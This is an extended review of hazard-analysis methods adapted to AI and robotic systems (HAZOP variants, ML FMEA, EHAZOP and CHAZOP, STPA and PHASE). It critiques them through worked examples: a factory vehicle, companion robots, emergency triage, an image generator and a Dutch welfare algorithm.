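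| Assumption | Calculation | Collisions a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four safeguards are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ten times better than the target |
| The anomaly detector shares the drift | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Exactly on target |
| In addition, the override and the stop button depend on the same operator | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times worse than the target |

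If the shop floor has changed in a way that misleads the main AI, a detector with similar training may also miss the change, in which case its failure probability becomes 1. An operator who has looked away will neither use the override nor press the button, so the two count as one safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1. In a real factory this depends on staffing, since the button still adds some protection if another worker on the floor can reach it.

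Complete dependence is the worst case. Suppose drift disables the anomaly detector only half the time. Its chance of failing is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. If the other three safeguards are independent, the result is 5.5 in a million, which still meets the target. A team would need test data to know which figure to use.

The lidar system gets the most credit, which Chambers justifies by saying that it uses a different sensor. But the vehicle already navigates partly by lidar, and the worksheet classes both systems as AI. If a newly polished floor caused both to fail, the result would be 1 in 10,000 even if the other three safeguards worked independently.

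In a second scenario, a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path. The target is 1 in a million a year, and Chambers arrives at 1 in 10 million by counting a fence among the safeguards. But if the starting figure of 0.1 a year already refers to people who have got past the fence, the fence should not be counted again, and the result only just meets the target.

This scenario also includes a conventional laser scanner that forces a stop without AI or an operator, which could help with drift. Chambers gives the scanner a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Adding it to the drift scenario would bring the figure from 1 in 10,000 back down to 1 in a million, provided that whatever makes the lidar fail does not also make the scanner fail.

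Chambers concludes that analysts cannot assume failures are independent, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. The study's fault tree, a diagram that traces a collision back to its possible causes, includes insufficient or biased training data twice, so one bad dataset could cause failures in two parts of the vehicle at once.

### Guide words for perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, concentrate on what a system believes about its surroundings. The part of a self-driving car that makes decisions has no other source to check this picture against, so it can choose correctly and still do something dangerous. An earlier version of HAZOP for software assumed simple data such as single numbers. Because camera images are much richer, Molloy and McDermid went back to the original guide words and reinterpreted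 them. They dropped BEFORE and AFTER and added INTERMITTENT. Five of the ten words, with their examples, are:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Misses something relevant | Pedestrians at a crossing, partly hidden by trees or other people |
| MORE | Finds more than is relevant | Joins in the concrete of a taxiway, detected as painted lines |
| OTHER THAN | Puts an object in the wrong class | The moon, which a Tesla took for an amber traffic light |
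| LATE | Identifies an object too late for safety | The pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona |
| INTERMITTENT | Sees an object in some images only, or keeps changing its class | The same pedestrian |

The Tempe crash, which killed Elaine Herzberg, is a good reason to add the guide word INTERMITTENT. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software never classed her as a pedestrian. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it classed her as a bicycle. Until then it had repeatedly changed its classification, each time discarding the record of her movement. At one point it predicted she would travel along the left-turn lanes when she was crossing the road. A team that considered only whether the car could detect an object in the road might have answered yes. Molloy and McDermid accept that INTERMITTENT could come under NO, but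 think analysts are more likely to consider such cases if the word is on the list.

Molloy and McDermid tried the method on paper, in a partial analysis of a lane-keeping system on motorways, A roads and city streets. One row applies the guide word LESS to the predicted curvature of the lane, meaning that the system underestimates how sharply the lane bends. A car's sideways acceleration in a bend is its speed squared divided by the bend's radius, and they cite a limit of 3 m/s² for normal driving. If a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) estimates the radius at 250 metres, it predicts an acceleration of 625 ÷ 250 = 2.5 m/s² and does not slow down. If the radius is really 150 metres, the acceleration is 4.2 m/s², and the car may run wide into oncoming traffic.

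This analysis produces long tables of very similar rows, in which mistakes are easy to make. The table for emergency braking swaps the effects of two errors, listing braking too early as the result of overestimating the distance to an obstacle and braking too late as the result of underestimating it. It therefore links the possible collision to the harmless error. The table for cruise control lists the effects correctly.

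Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway, and reply that the malfunctions in their examples reached deployed vehicles. This shows a need for better analysis, but not that these guide words would have met that need. When they wrote the paper, they were applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building. They analyse one type of sensor at a time and leave failures shared by several sensors to later work, so their tables would not have settled the doubts about the factory vehicle's lidar.

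### Three levels of analysis in HILLS

A team can use a guide word such as NO to record that the vehicle missed the worker in dark overalls, but it still has to find out how the detector developed this flaw. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan and colleagues (2022) propose HILLS, a method in which a team carries out a separate HAZOP at each of three levels. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find a dock.

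- At the *system level*, the team examines users, hardware and data transmission much as in ordinary HAZOP. If no data arrives from the camera, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. An acoustic guidance system could take over.
- At the *lifecycle level*, the team examines how people collected and labelled the data, chose the settings and installed the model. LESS now means too little data, and PART OF means an incomplete structure, definition or setting.
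- At the *inner level*, the team examines the network itself, layer by layer if it has up to five layers and in larger blocks otherwise.

HILLS also adds guide words, including WRONG, INVALID, INCAPABLE (for data that nobody can label) and PERTURBED (for data that an attacker has altered). Qi and colleagues call a problem at either of the lower levels a *latent hazard*, because it cannot cause an accident until it affects the vehicle's behaviour. For example, mislabelled images can make the detector less accurate, so that the vehicle misclassifies an obstacle and fails to turn.

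The lifecycle level is the more useful addition because the team examines people's work, where it can find and correct mistakes. The inner level is less convincing. One of its rows lists "wrong outputs" as the latent hazard, too few layers as the cause, and a deeper network as the remedy. This is general advice about network design and doesn't help the team predict which obstacle the vehicle will miss. Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip this level if it has already dealt with every hazard at the higher levels.

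Connecting the levels is the hardest part. HILLS relies partly on matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level suggests a link to "no action" at the system level. But experts may choose different words for the same problem, and Qi and colleagues concede that the matching works only in the ideal case. They also sketch a network that links threats, causes and remedies using made-up probabilities, and they describe its practical use as an open challenge. They ran the trial themselves and covered only the perception part of the underwater vehicle.

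### An FMEA of the development process

The self-driving truck developer Torc has applied FMEA to the process of making a model. Factories have long used a form of FMEA that lists what can go wrong at each step of production. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues treat machine learning as a production process of eleven steps, from requesting data to studying the model's performance in use. For each step, they list failures, causes and remedies in a template that anyone can download and alter.

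Some entries concern mistakes that would be hard to see in the finished model. For instance, if data collection takes too long, the season may change before developers train the model. If they derive the test data from the training data, the test results will be falsely reassuring. The template also advises against letting a model keep learning in use, because it could acquire untested behaviour.

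Other entries pair a failure with a remedy that does not address it. For the wrong choice of algorithm, the paper recommends tuning the model's settings, which cannot make an unsuitable algorithm suitable. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the developers suggested a better remedy, training two or three kinds of model in the same way and comparing the results. A team that used the template only as a checklist might not notice that the listed remedy does not fit the failure.

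At the same event, they explained how the method complements an analysis of the vehicle. When a vehicle fails to recognise something, safety analysts often just recommend better training data. A step-by-step review might show that the images were adequate but the people labelling them made a systematic error.

The method needs a hazard analysis because the severity of a labelling error depends on what the vehicle will do with the result. The developers do not present the method as a replacement for that analysis, but they are less cautious in suggesting that a good process will produce a good model. A team could carry out all eleven steps well and still end up with a detector that performs poorly in fog.

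The original paper, which Torc presented in April 2025, contained no worked application. By that June, Torc had spent several months trying the method on one of its models. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and calls the method "proven". Because the method's developers led this work, it is better evidence that teams can use the method than that it makes their products safer. The developers added an opening stage, in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards in the whole system, and another for preparing the correct answers or rewards from which a model learns. New criteria for severity, occurrence and detection address ambiguities that teams found when they applied the traditional ones. Clearer criteria should help different teams give similar scores, but they do not make it valid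 to multiply those scores.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) widens FMEA further, to the tools an AI system uses and the organisation that runs it. AI-FMEA records the observable signals of each failure along with its causes and controls. The failures it covers include planning errors by AI agents and changes to the documents a system retrieves, which can alter its output without retraining. It also covers unclear procedures for reporting problems. For example, a worker on the factory floor might see the vehicle begin to drift but not know who has the authority to take it out of service.

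## HAZOP adapted to ethical harm

The versions of HAZOP for machine learning mostly compare a system with its design intent. EHAZOP (ethical HAZOP) instead compares a robot with what its user expects, so a team can find ethical hazards even when the robot works exactly as designed. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire and four colleagues first presented EHAZOP in 2024.

### How a session works

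Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, describe the current version. A group of five to seven people works through it with a facilitator:

1. The participants read a plain description of the robot, see it working and ask questions about it.
2. They choose one of its functions, a feature of its physical design, or the amount of autonomy it has in some function.
3. They apply a guide word to that choice, which produces a question such as "What if the robot did this earlier than the user expects?"
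4. They discuss whether ethical harm could follow. They record any hazard they find, under its name in BS 8611 if it has one.

There are eight guide words. The invented examples below apply them to a robot that reminds a woman to take her medication.

| Guide word | Compared with what the user expects, the function or feature is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | Greater or increased | The robot repeats the reminder every minute until she takes the pill |
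| LESS | Smaller or diminished | It speaks once, too quietly for her to hear |
| EARLY | Earlier | It speaks while she has visitors, who learn that she is ill |
| LATE | Later | She has stopped watching the clock herself, so she takes the pill late |
| OPPOSITE | The opposite | She expects help with remembering, but gets worse at remembering without the robot |
| DIFFERENT | Different in some other way | It sounds like a nurse giving an order |
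| IN ADDITION | Accompanied by something else | It also tells her daughter whether she took the pill |
| NEVER | Missing | It stays silent while charging, and she assumes that no pill is due |

The report to the daughter counts as a deviation even if the designers intended it, as long as the mother does not know about it.

Not every combination makes sense, and Menon and colleagues treat the questions as starting points for discussion. Even so, the number of questions grows quickly. For a robot with three functions, a team has seven things to examine: the three functions, the robot's autonomy in each, and its physical design. Applying eight guide words to each produces 56 questions, which would take more than four and a half hours at five minutes per question.

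The list of guide words is not yet settled. Stories and Computing, the developers' project website, lists ten and adds the robot's movement and its "preliminary interactions" (contact with the user beyond its prescribed functions) to what a team should examine. The site's explanation of DIFFERENT is a copy of the one for MORE. In the list that Menon and Rainer published in early 2025, REVERSE means the opposite of "the writer's assumed intent", a definition left over from a related method for improving stories. The later article has neither error, so its list is the better choice for a team starting now.

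### A robot that offers company

The developers first tried EHAZOP on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen that can move about and direct its gaze. In one social function they examined, the robot detects from the user's activity and facial expression that she is lonely and offers to set up a video call with a relative.

With the guideword MORE, the team asks what would happen if the robot did more of this than she expects. She may have thought it would offer a call only when she said she was lonely. But to judge her mood from her face and movements, it has to watch her, probably for much of the day, so she loses privacy. She may also never have agreed to being watched, or may have forgotten that she agreed, which the participants recorded separately as a lack of informed consent.

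MORE can also refer to the offers themselves. If the robot suggests a call several times a day, a woman who was content on her own may begin to think she must be lonely. The participants called this *erosion of confidence*, meaning that the robot's prompts make her doubt her desires and feelings. She may even come to see her facial expressions as a problem, which the participants classed as a form of dehumanisation.

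Combining MORE with AUTONOMY gives a robot that decides more for itself than the user expects. It acted on signs of loneliness without being asked to look for them, so she might reasonably conclude that it also monitors her in other ways and would notice if she fell. The hazard is deception, which can occur without anyone telling her anything false. The participants described it as the user believing that the robot is monitoring her when it is not.

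The guide word OPPOSITE covers the possibility that an offer of comfort may have the reverse effect. Some cultures value seclusion, silence or meditation, but the robot treats a quiet afternoon alone as a problem to fix. BS 8611 lists this hazard as a lack of respect for cultural diversity. The participants also identified a less obvious hazard, which they named *lack of associative control*. The robot presents a call as a remedy for a bad mood, so the user may come to associate talking to her family with being unhappy.

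Different guide words can lead to the same hazard. Menon and Rainer's summary of this workshop puts deception under OPPOSITE, alone or combined with AUTONOMY. This also makes sense if the user expects the robot to watch over her and it does the opposite. A designer can fix the robot without knowing which word exposed the problem, but the word would matter to anyone who wanted to shorten the list by dropping those that reveal the fewest hazards.

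### The evidence from two workshops

The five participants in the first workshop had devised the method themselves. They recorded 21 applications of ethical hazards, two of which BS 8611 did not fully cover: erosion of confidence and lack of associative control. Because the participants knew what kind of answer the method should produce, their success with it is weak evidence of how well other people would do.

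The second workshop is better evidence because the participants were outsiders. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield spent half a day considering Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot, as part of an event on computer ethics. They covered the same three functions as the first group: the medication reminder, the video call, and a coach that suggests stretching exercises when the user has not moved for a while.

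This brought the number of hazards missing from BS 8611 to three. The third was *cultural flattening*, in which a user takes the robot's prompts to represent a culture she ought to join and gradually loses touch with her own. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that it is related to the standard's entry on cultural diversity, so how new it is depends on how broadly that entry is read. Their combined list for both workshops has 16 entries, fewer than the 21 from the first workshop alone. The two totals evidently count different things, so they are not a sound basis for comparing the groups.

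The most favourable result comes from a questionnaire, in which 75% of the pupils who answered the relevant question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. Menon and colleagues do not say how many answered, but it cannot have been all 13, since no whole number of pupils out of 13 comes to 75%. The figure fits 4, 8 or 12 answers, which would mean that 3, 6 or 9 pupils agreed.

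It is also the pupils' guess about what they would have done in other circumstances. They thought they would have missed the hazards of dehumanisation, lack of privacy and cultural flattening. BS 8611 already lists the first two, so a group that simply read the standard might have found them as well, but there was no comparison group to test this. When the pupils rated the parts of the method, team-working scored 97% and the structured questions 85%. This suggests that some of the benefit came from discussing the robot together, which a group could have done without guide words.

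Neither group had time to try every guide word on every function, so the list of hazards is incomplete. Menon and colleagues did not recruit either group from the frail or isolated people these functions would serve. The adults were all university researchers, and the pupils had to imagine what a lonely person on medication would expect. The pupils did spot the lack of respect for other cultures faster than the researchers had. Menon and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between the groups. That would support their case for involving a wider range of people, but it is a single observation.

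### Descriptions that lay people can follow

People cannot say what they would expect of a robot they do not understand, so the companion method CHAZOP (creative HAZOP) is used to write descriptions that participants without technical training can follow. These can be, for example, a user story or a short piece of fiction about life with the robot. Menon and colleagues call the two methods the X-HAZOP family.

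In CHAZOP, a team applies six guide words (TOO MUCH, EARLY, LATE, DIFFERENT, IN ADDITION and NEVER) to the plot, setting, characters, theme, structure and point of view of a draft text. Suppose a draft tells how the robot Ari cheered up a widower and mentions its camera only in the last paragraph. LATE would prompt the team to ask whether readers should learn about the camera sooner. DIFFERENT might reveal that the draft describes Ari as "noticing" things on one page and "monitoring" them on another.

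The description also influences the analysis. If the story opens with the camera, participants will expect Ari to watch the user, and the guide word MORE may no longer lead them to identify a loss of privacy. If the story leaves the camera out, they may never ask about it. Whoever writes the description therefore helps to set the standard for judging the robot, which is a reason to have someone outside the development team check the description.

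The developers have tested CHAZOP only on fiction, and none of the texts described a robot. In two workshops at an arts centre in Belfast, about ten professional and amateur writers used it on each other's stories, which were about 5,000 words long and took about an hour each. Four people rated the method. Their average agreement was 87.5% that it helped them to produce accessible texts and 93.5% that it helped them to criticise other people's. Menon and colleagues plan a workshop that will run both methods from beginning to end.

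### Whose expectations count

Menon and Rainer define an ethical hazard by the gap between a system and its *stakeholders'* expectations, but the guide words refer only to the *user*. In the video-call example, the relative who receives the calls is also a stakeholder. She may expect the robot to call her when her father is ill, and assume he is well if it doesn't. A visitor who walks past the camera also has expectations. A team that considers only the father will overlook both of them, so it needs to specify which stakeholder each guide-word question is about.

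Some expectations are unjust. If a man expects the robot to report on his wife's movements, a robot that refuses does LESS than he expects. EHAZOP does not treat every deviation as a hazard, so the participants must still decide whether harm would follow. In this case, they can conclude that the robot is right to refuse.

Low expectations are a bigger problem, as with the resident who is used to cameras. Three invented cases show what a team would find by comparing the robot with each of three standards:

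| What the robot does | Compared with the design intent | Compared with the user's expectations | Compared with what she agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches her face all day, as designed; she agreed to this in a long form and has forgotten | No deviation | MORE monitoring | No deviation |
| Never offers a call, because of a software fault; nobody told her that it could | NEVER | No deviation | No deviation |
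| Sends recordings to the manufacturer, as designed; she assumes that all such devices do, but agreed only to their use at home | No deviation | No deviation | MORE sharing |

Each comparison finds one deviation that the other two miss, so replacing the design intent with the user's expectations finds one deviation but misses another. In *HCI HAZOP* (HCI stands for human-computer interaction), Watson keeps the design intent as the reference but widens the search for consequences to any harm to the people involved. This would catch the software fault but not the other two cases, in which the robot works as designed. Watson tried the method in two online pilot workshops and found it promising even for people with no training.

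Discussing expectations will also miss harms that appear only when someone compares groups, as the hiring tool's extra rejections did. For example, Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, so the robot might be worse at reading the faces of people who have it and offer them calls at the wrong times.

In the project website's list, the prompt AS WELL AS covers harm from side effects "unperceived by the user", such as the robot building up a record of the user's moods. The 2025 article uses IN ADDITION instead and defines it by what the user expects. A team could restore the older meaning without losing anything.

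### Starting from a list of hazards

Winfield and colleagues assessed the robot toys RoboTed and Purrble by starting with the hazards in BS 8611 and asking which of them each toy might present. An EHAZOP team instead starts with the robot's functions and turns to the standard when it needs a name for a hazard it has found. Winfield and colleagues' ethical risk assessment has three stages: identifying the hazards, judging how serious the risks are, and deciding what to do about them. EHAZOP covers only the first stage.

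For RoboTed, Winfield and colleagues listed 13 hazards, rated four of them high, eight medium and one low, and proposed a design change for each. Two of the four high ratings concern misplaced trust in the child-minder mode, so a manufacturer can see where to start. EHAZOP's table doesn't show whether erosion of confidence is more urgent than robot addiction. In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues use a related method to find unfairness in processes such as hiring, and they rate each hazard for impact and likelihood. An EHAZOP team could add similar columns.

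The Purrble assessment includes a hazard that an analysis of the user's expectations would probably miss, because the toy would still be behaving exactly as its owner expects. The toy helps children to calm down, so it could become a sign that its owner has mental health difficulties, and other children might bully her. Winfield and colleagues say that such indirect risks are hard to find from BS 8611 alone, and credit the co-authors' mix of backgrounds, which included psychology, robotics and ethics. Two of the eleven co-authors had also written the research behind the toy's design, so people close to the work were assessing it, as in the first EHAZOP workshop.

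EHAZOP's advantage over this approach is that a less experienced team can ask the same questions in the same order. A practical way to combine the two would be to use the guide words to find hazards, check the result against BS 8611, and then rate the risks and choose remedies as Winfield and colleagues did.

They also raise the question of cost, which the work on EHAZOP leaves aside. A toy with every safeguard might be harder to sell, and they leave open whether companies could still make an adequate return. For Ari, the surest way to protect the user's privacy would be to stop the robot watching for loneliness, but that would remove the function altogether.

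### Beyond assistive robots

Menon and Rainer conclude that their techniques work effectively for "safety-critical systems", but the system they tested was a social robot in a demonstration house. The later article is more careful, saying that transfer to industrial robots and safety-critical systems is untried and may be difficult because end users often know little about how such machines work. The project website recommends EHAZOP only for public-facing robots, though it adds that the AI need not have a body.

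The self-driving factory vehicle shows both the difficulty and a possible use. A worker in dark overalls has no expectations about training data, so he cannot help find faults in it. He does expect the vehicle to stop for him as reliably as it stops for a colleague in a bright vest. If it stops less reliably for him, the guide word LESS describes the problem well. His mistaken confidence is also dangerous, and managers can correct it while the engineers work on the detector.

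No application of EHAZOP seems to have been published in 2026. The closest is *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which cites X-HAZOP as an extension of HAZOP to ethical hazards but uses STPA and SHARD, an adaptation of HAZOP for computer systems, for its own analysis. The paper's robot, MammoBot, uses two arms to support patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. The team dealt with some ethical concerns in other ways, by tracking patients with thermal sensors instead of ordinary cameras to protect their privacy and by consulting a charity for people with spinal injuries.

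MammoBot would be a demanding test for EHAZOP because a patient would meet the robot only once every three years and would have few settled expectations beyond what the radiographer told her a few minutes earlier. The safety analysis also partly overlaps with EHAZOP. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from badly timed actions and from people misreading what the robot was doing, and STPA includes a check on whether an operator misunderstands the system. EHAZOP could add non-physical harms, such as the patient's distress at being held, partly undressed, for longer than she expected.

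## STPA applied to social and ethical harm

An STPA team starts from a loss and works back to whoever could have prevented it, whereas an EHAZOP team starts from what would surprise a user. STPA's first step needs no change to cover ethical harm, because a team can list that harm as a loss. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking the ethics of AI systems, lists loss of fairness alongside loss of assets and reputation. The later steps are harder because analysts have to treat an unfair result as a failure of control.

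### Why analysts look at control and feedback

A model can do exactly what its developers specified while the organisation around it has no way to notice or correct unfair results. Dobbe explains such cases using four things that any controller, human or software, needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate picture of how the process behaves. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the risk-profiling system could influence decisions, but it used illegitimate inputs, did not account for what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards. Dobbe's remedy includes a proper way for families to appeal, which improving the algorithm would not have provided.

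*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the most capable AI models. Researchers are still working out how to interpret what happens inside these models, but analysts can already examine events in the surrounding system, which can also cause hazards.

### An illustration: ranking emergency patients

This example is fictional. An emergency department uses a learned model to rank arriving patients by urgency. A triage nurse enters each patient's symptoms and readings, sees the model's rank and can change it. The team names two losses and two hazards:

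- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers an avoidable injury.
- **L-2:** Patients with equal need receive unequal care.
- **H-1:** A patient who needs urgent treatment is too far down the queue to get it in time (L-1).
- **H-2:** The queue places patients who speak little English below equally urgent patients who speak it well (L-1, L-2).

On a quiet night, when doctors can see everyone at once, H-2 does no damage. A full waiting room turns it into a loss.

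The control structure, written as a table, looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets conditions for using the model; can suspend it | Hospital's yearly report on overall accuracy and serious incidents |
| Hospital management | Chooses the model; sets staffing and the rules for changing a rank | Average waiting times; incident reports |
| Triage nurse | Accepts or changes the rank; reassesses waiting patients | Model's rank; patient's readings, appearance and words |
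| Model | Proposes a rank | What the nurse enters, but not what later happens to the patient |
| Patient | None, but can ask for another look or complain | What the nurse says |

The patient bears both losses and commands nobody. Someone who speaks little English will also find it hardest to ask for another look.

The team then takes one of the nurse's commands, "raise this patient's priority", and looks for the four ways in which it can be unsafe:

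| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The nurse accepts a low rank for a woman with a serious infection who cannot describe her symptoms in English (H-1, H-2) |
| Given when it should not be | The nurse moves up a man who argues fluently, ahead of sicker people (H-1, H-2) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The nurse raises the woman's priority only after she collapses (H-1) |
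| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The nurse's change lapses when the model next updates the queue, before a doctor has seen the woman (H-1) |

The model learned from past records in which staff wrote shorter notes, with fewer symptoms, about patients they could not easily talk to. It therefore ranks some of these patients too low. The nurse could correct this, but management has told her only the overall error rate, so she believes the ranks are equally reliable for everyone and might accept the low rank.

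Suppose 5% of urgent patients speak little English and the model ranks 12% of them too low, compared with 4% of other urgent patients. The overall rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 4%, or 4.4%. The hospital's limit is 5%, so the model meets its specification and the regulator receives a satisfactory report. The nurse also follows the rules.

The resulting constraint is that *the hospital must not rely on the model's ranks for any group of patients until it has measured how often the model ranks that group's urgent patients too low*. To meet it, staff would have to record which patients need an interpreter and compare the model's ranks with later diagnoses. A nurse would assess these patients without the model until the results are acceptable. The regulator would ask for results by group.

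Testing the model alone would also have exposed the gap, if someone had thought to separate the results by language. Unlike such a test, the STPA shows who would have received those results and who could have acted on them.

### First impressions from 30 practitioners

Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University has led several studies of whether AI developers could use this kind of analysis. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. Rismani explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. She spent about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it, and alternated which came first between interviews.

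The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. They liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and losses, and noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. But many already knew something like FMEA, whereas parts of STPA were unfamiliar to them.

One researcher pointed out that to protect a social group, a company needs data showing who belongs to it, and that such data are often hard to collect. This difficulty would also affect the triage constraint.

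None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, and they ran out of time to comment properly on STPA's last step, in which analysts look for causes. The interviews are evidence that the method appeals to practitioners, but not that it works.

### Trying both methods on an image generator

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, next applied both methods, unaltered, to software that generates images from text. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models. Rismani then led a separate FMEA and STPA for each of three stages:

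| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals do not show that the methods performed equally well, because the lists were incomplete and their entries were different kinds of things. The contents of the lists are more informative. With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also delete new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product could serve artists from those groups badly.

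Only the STPA covered relations between teams. The analysts found, for example, that the team responsible for ethical requirements might send its filtering rules to the product team too late to implement, and that the product team might never see the results of the filter that checked finished images.

Part of this difference may come from how the analysts set up the FMEA. For the data stage, they listed six filtering steps and looked for failures in each. If they had included "agree the filtering rules" as a step, they might have found the delay with FMEA too. The same person also led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other.

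### PHASE, a guide for AI teams

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, turned this experience into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guide for people who build AI and have no background in safety engineering. It keeps STPA's four steps but adapts them:

1. **Losses and boundaries.** The team considers physical harm, poor performance and social harms such as loss of privacy. It draws boundaries around stages of development and use, because developers control the data and design but not exactly what a model learns.
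2. **Control structure.** The same component can have different roles. A medical alert is feedback if a doctor may ignore it, but it controls the doctor if the hospital requires her to act on it.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The team looks for malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination. Whether an action is unsafe often depends on its social setting as well as its timing.
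4. **Causes.** The team also considers how retraining, updates or wider use might change what a system does faster than anyone adapts the safeguards.

Rismani and her co-authors developed the guide through three cases: the image generator, an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning, and a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis in premature babies. The sepsis model is closest to the triage example. It was running in the background for research, and doctors were not yet using its predictions. The analysis identified 33 unsafe control actions across data collection, model development and clinical use, including issuing so many alarms that doctors begin to ignore them.

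The sepsis case also shows how an analysis can omit an ethical loss. The text warns that a poorly tuned model could treat some groups of babies unfairly and calls this a loss of "equity (L5)", but the list of losses gives L5 as loss of quality and does not include equity. A team working from the list could check every loss without comparing how the model treats different groups of babies.

Rismani and colleagues tried the guide with graduate students and at workshops, which helped them make it easier to follow. Testing its value would still require comparing the hazards that AI teams find with and without it.

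### Mapping a public algorithm with outsiders

Safety engineers usually carry out STPA with people who build or run the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) also included outsiders in its study of Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law and does not learn from data. The city describes it in its public register of algorithms.

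The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. Six participants annotated a draft map of the system in three-hour workshops. The researchers merged the six maps and completed the STPA themselves.

They treated opacity as a *system hazard*, meaning a condition that endangers several people in different ways. A caseworker, a citizen and an ombudsman might all need to know why Avola recommended a refusal. The researchers described four ways in which things could go wrong:

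- A caseworker trusts the program too much and approves a refusal based on out-of-date records.
- The city handles complaints one at a time, so nobody spots a repeated error and asks the developer to correct it.
- The ombudsman cannot find out how anyone tested the program, and so cannot answer a citizen's complaint.
- Campaigners cannot get enough evidence to bring a case to court.

Each of the last three safeguards should catch what the earlier ones miss, but a lack of information about the program's errors weakens all three. The register listed two impact assessments that the city had completed, but not their findings. The researchers obtained one of the assessments from the city. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

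These scenarios are possibilities, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. The study did not include benefit applicants or Avola's developers. It does show that opacity can be a hazard even without machine learning, since better documentation would remove much of the opacity in this case.

### Systems that learn by trial and error

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried out RL-STPA, the version of STPA for reinforcement learning, by testing how well their simulated delivery drone avoided a tree in different winds. It succeeded on every flight in calm air, on 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres a second, on 55% at 9 metres a second and on 40% at 18. They attributed the failures mainly to steering corrections of the wrong strength. They then added windy conditions and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles to the training, but did not report whether the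 drone improved.

The success rates don't account for the times the drone came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres, which happened even in calm air. Senczyszyn and colleagues had listed this as a separate hazard, but they still judged the drone safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second. An STPA team should count such near misses as well as crashes.

Senczyszyn and colleagues counted injury, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission as losses, so RL-STPA has not yet dealt with ethical harm. It could do so for an insulin pump that uses reinforcement learning to set doses. Clinical trials of drug doses often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minority groups. Developers hope reinforcement learning will fit the dose to each patient, but it could work less well for people missing from the data. An analyst could vary the simulated patient,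 as Senczyszyn and colleagues varied the wind, and compare how often each group receives a dangerous dose.

### Cost and expertise

One product manager interviewed by Rismani and colleagues thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use these methods. Others pointed out that companies reward product teams for launches, which a hazard analysis can delay. Staff who assess a risk may also lack the authority to act on their findings.

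The analysis itself need not take long. In the image-generator study, Rismani and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or about 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses. That excludes the workshops and interviews, and the insulin case involved eight months of regular meetings with specialists. A company's own staff would already have much of the knowledge gathered in these conversations. PHASE recommends starting with a diagram of three or four controllers and controlled processes.

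Training and templates do not give anyone the authority to delay a launch. Rismani and colleagues note that medical-device and car makers adopted safety engineering alongside changes in regulation and company organisation, and AI companies will probably need similar pressure.

### Who names the losses and draws the diagram

PHASE includes a worked example on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The example lists four losses: the reputation of Northpointe, the company behind the software; justice; the judge's credibility; and privacy. "Loss of justice" could include the extra months a defendant spends in prison because of a wrong prediction, but defendants would probably have listed that harm separately and first.

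Rismani and colleagues reply that a written list at least makes omissions visible and open to challenge. They also suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare results. But only people who see the list can notice what it omits, so the team should show it to those who bear the risk. The Avola study supports bringing in outsiders. Civil society staff added ways to complain, which the register had left out, and municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software.

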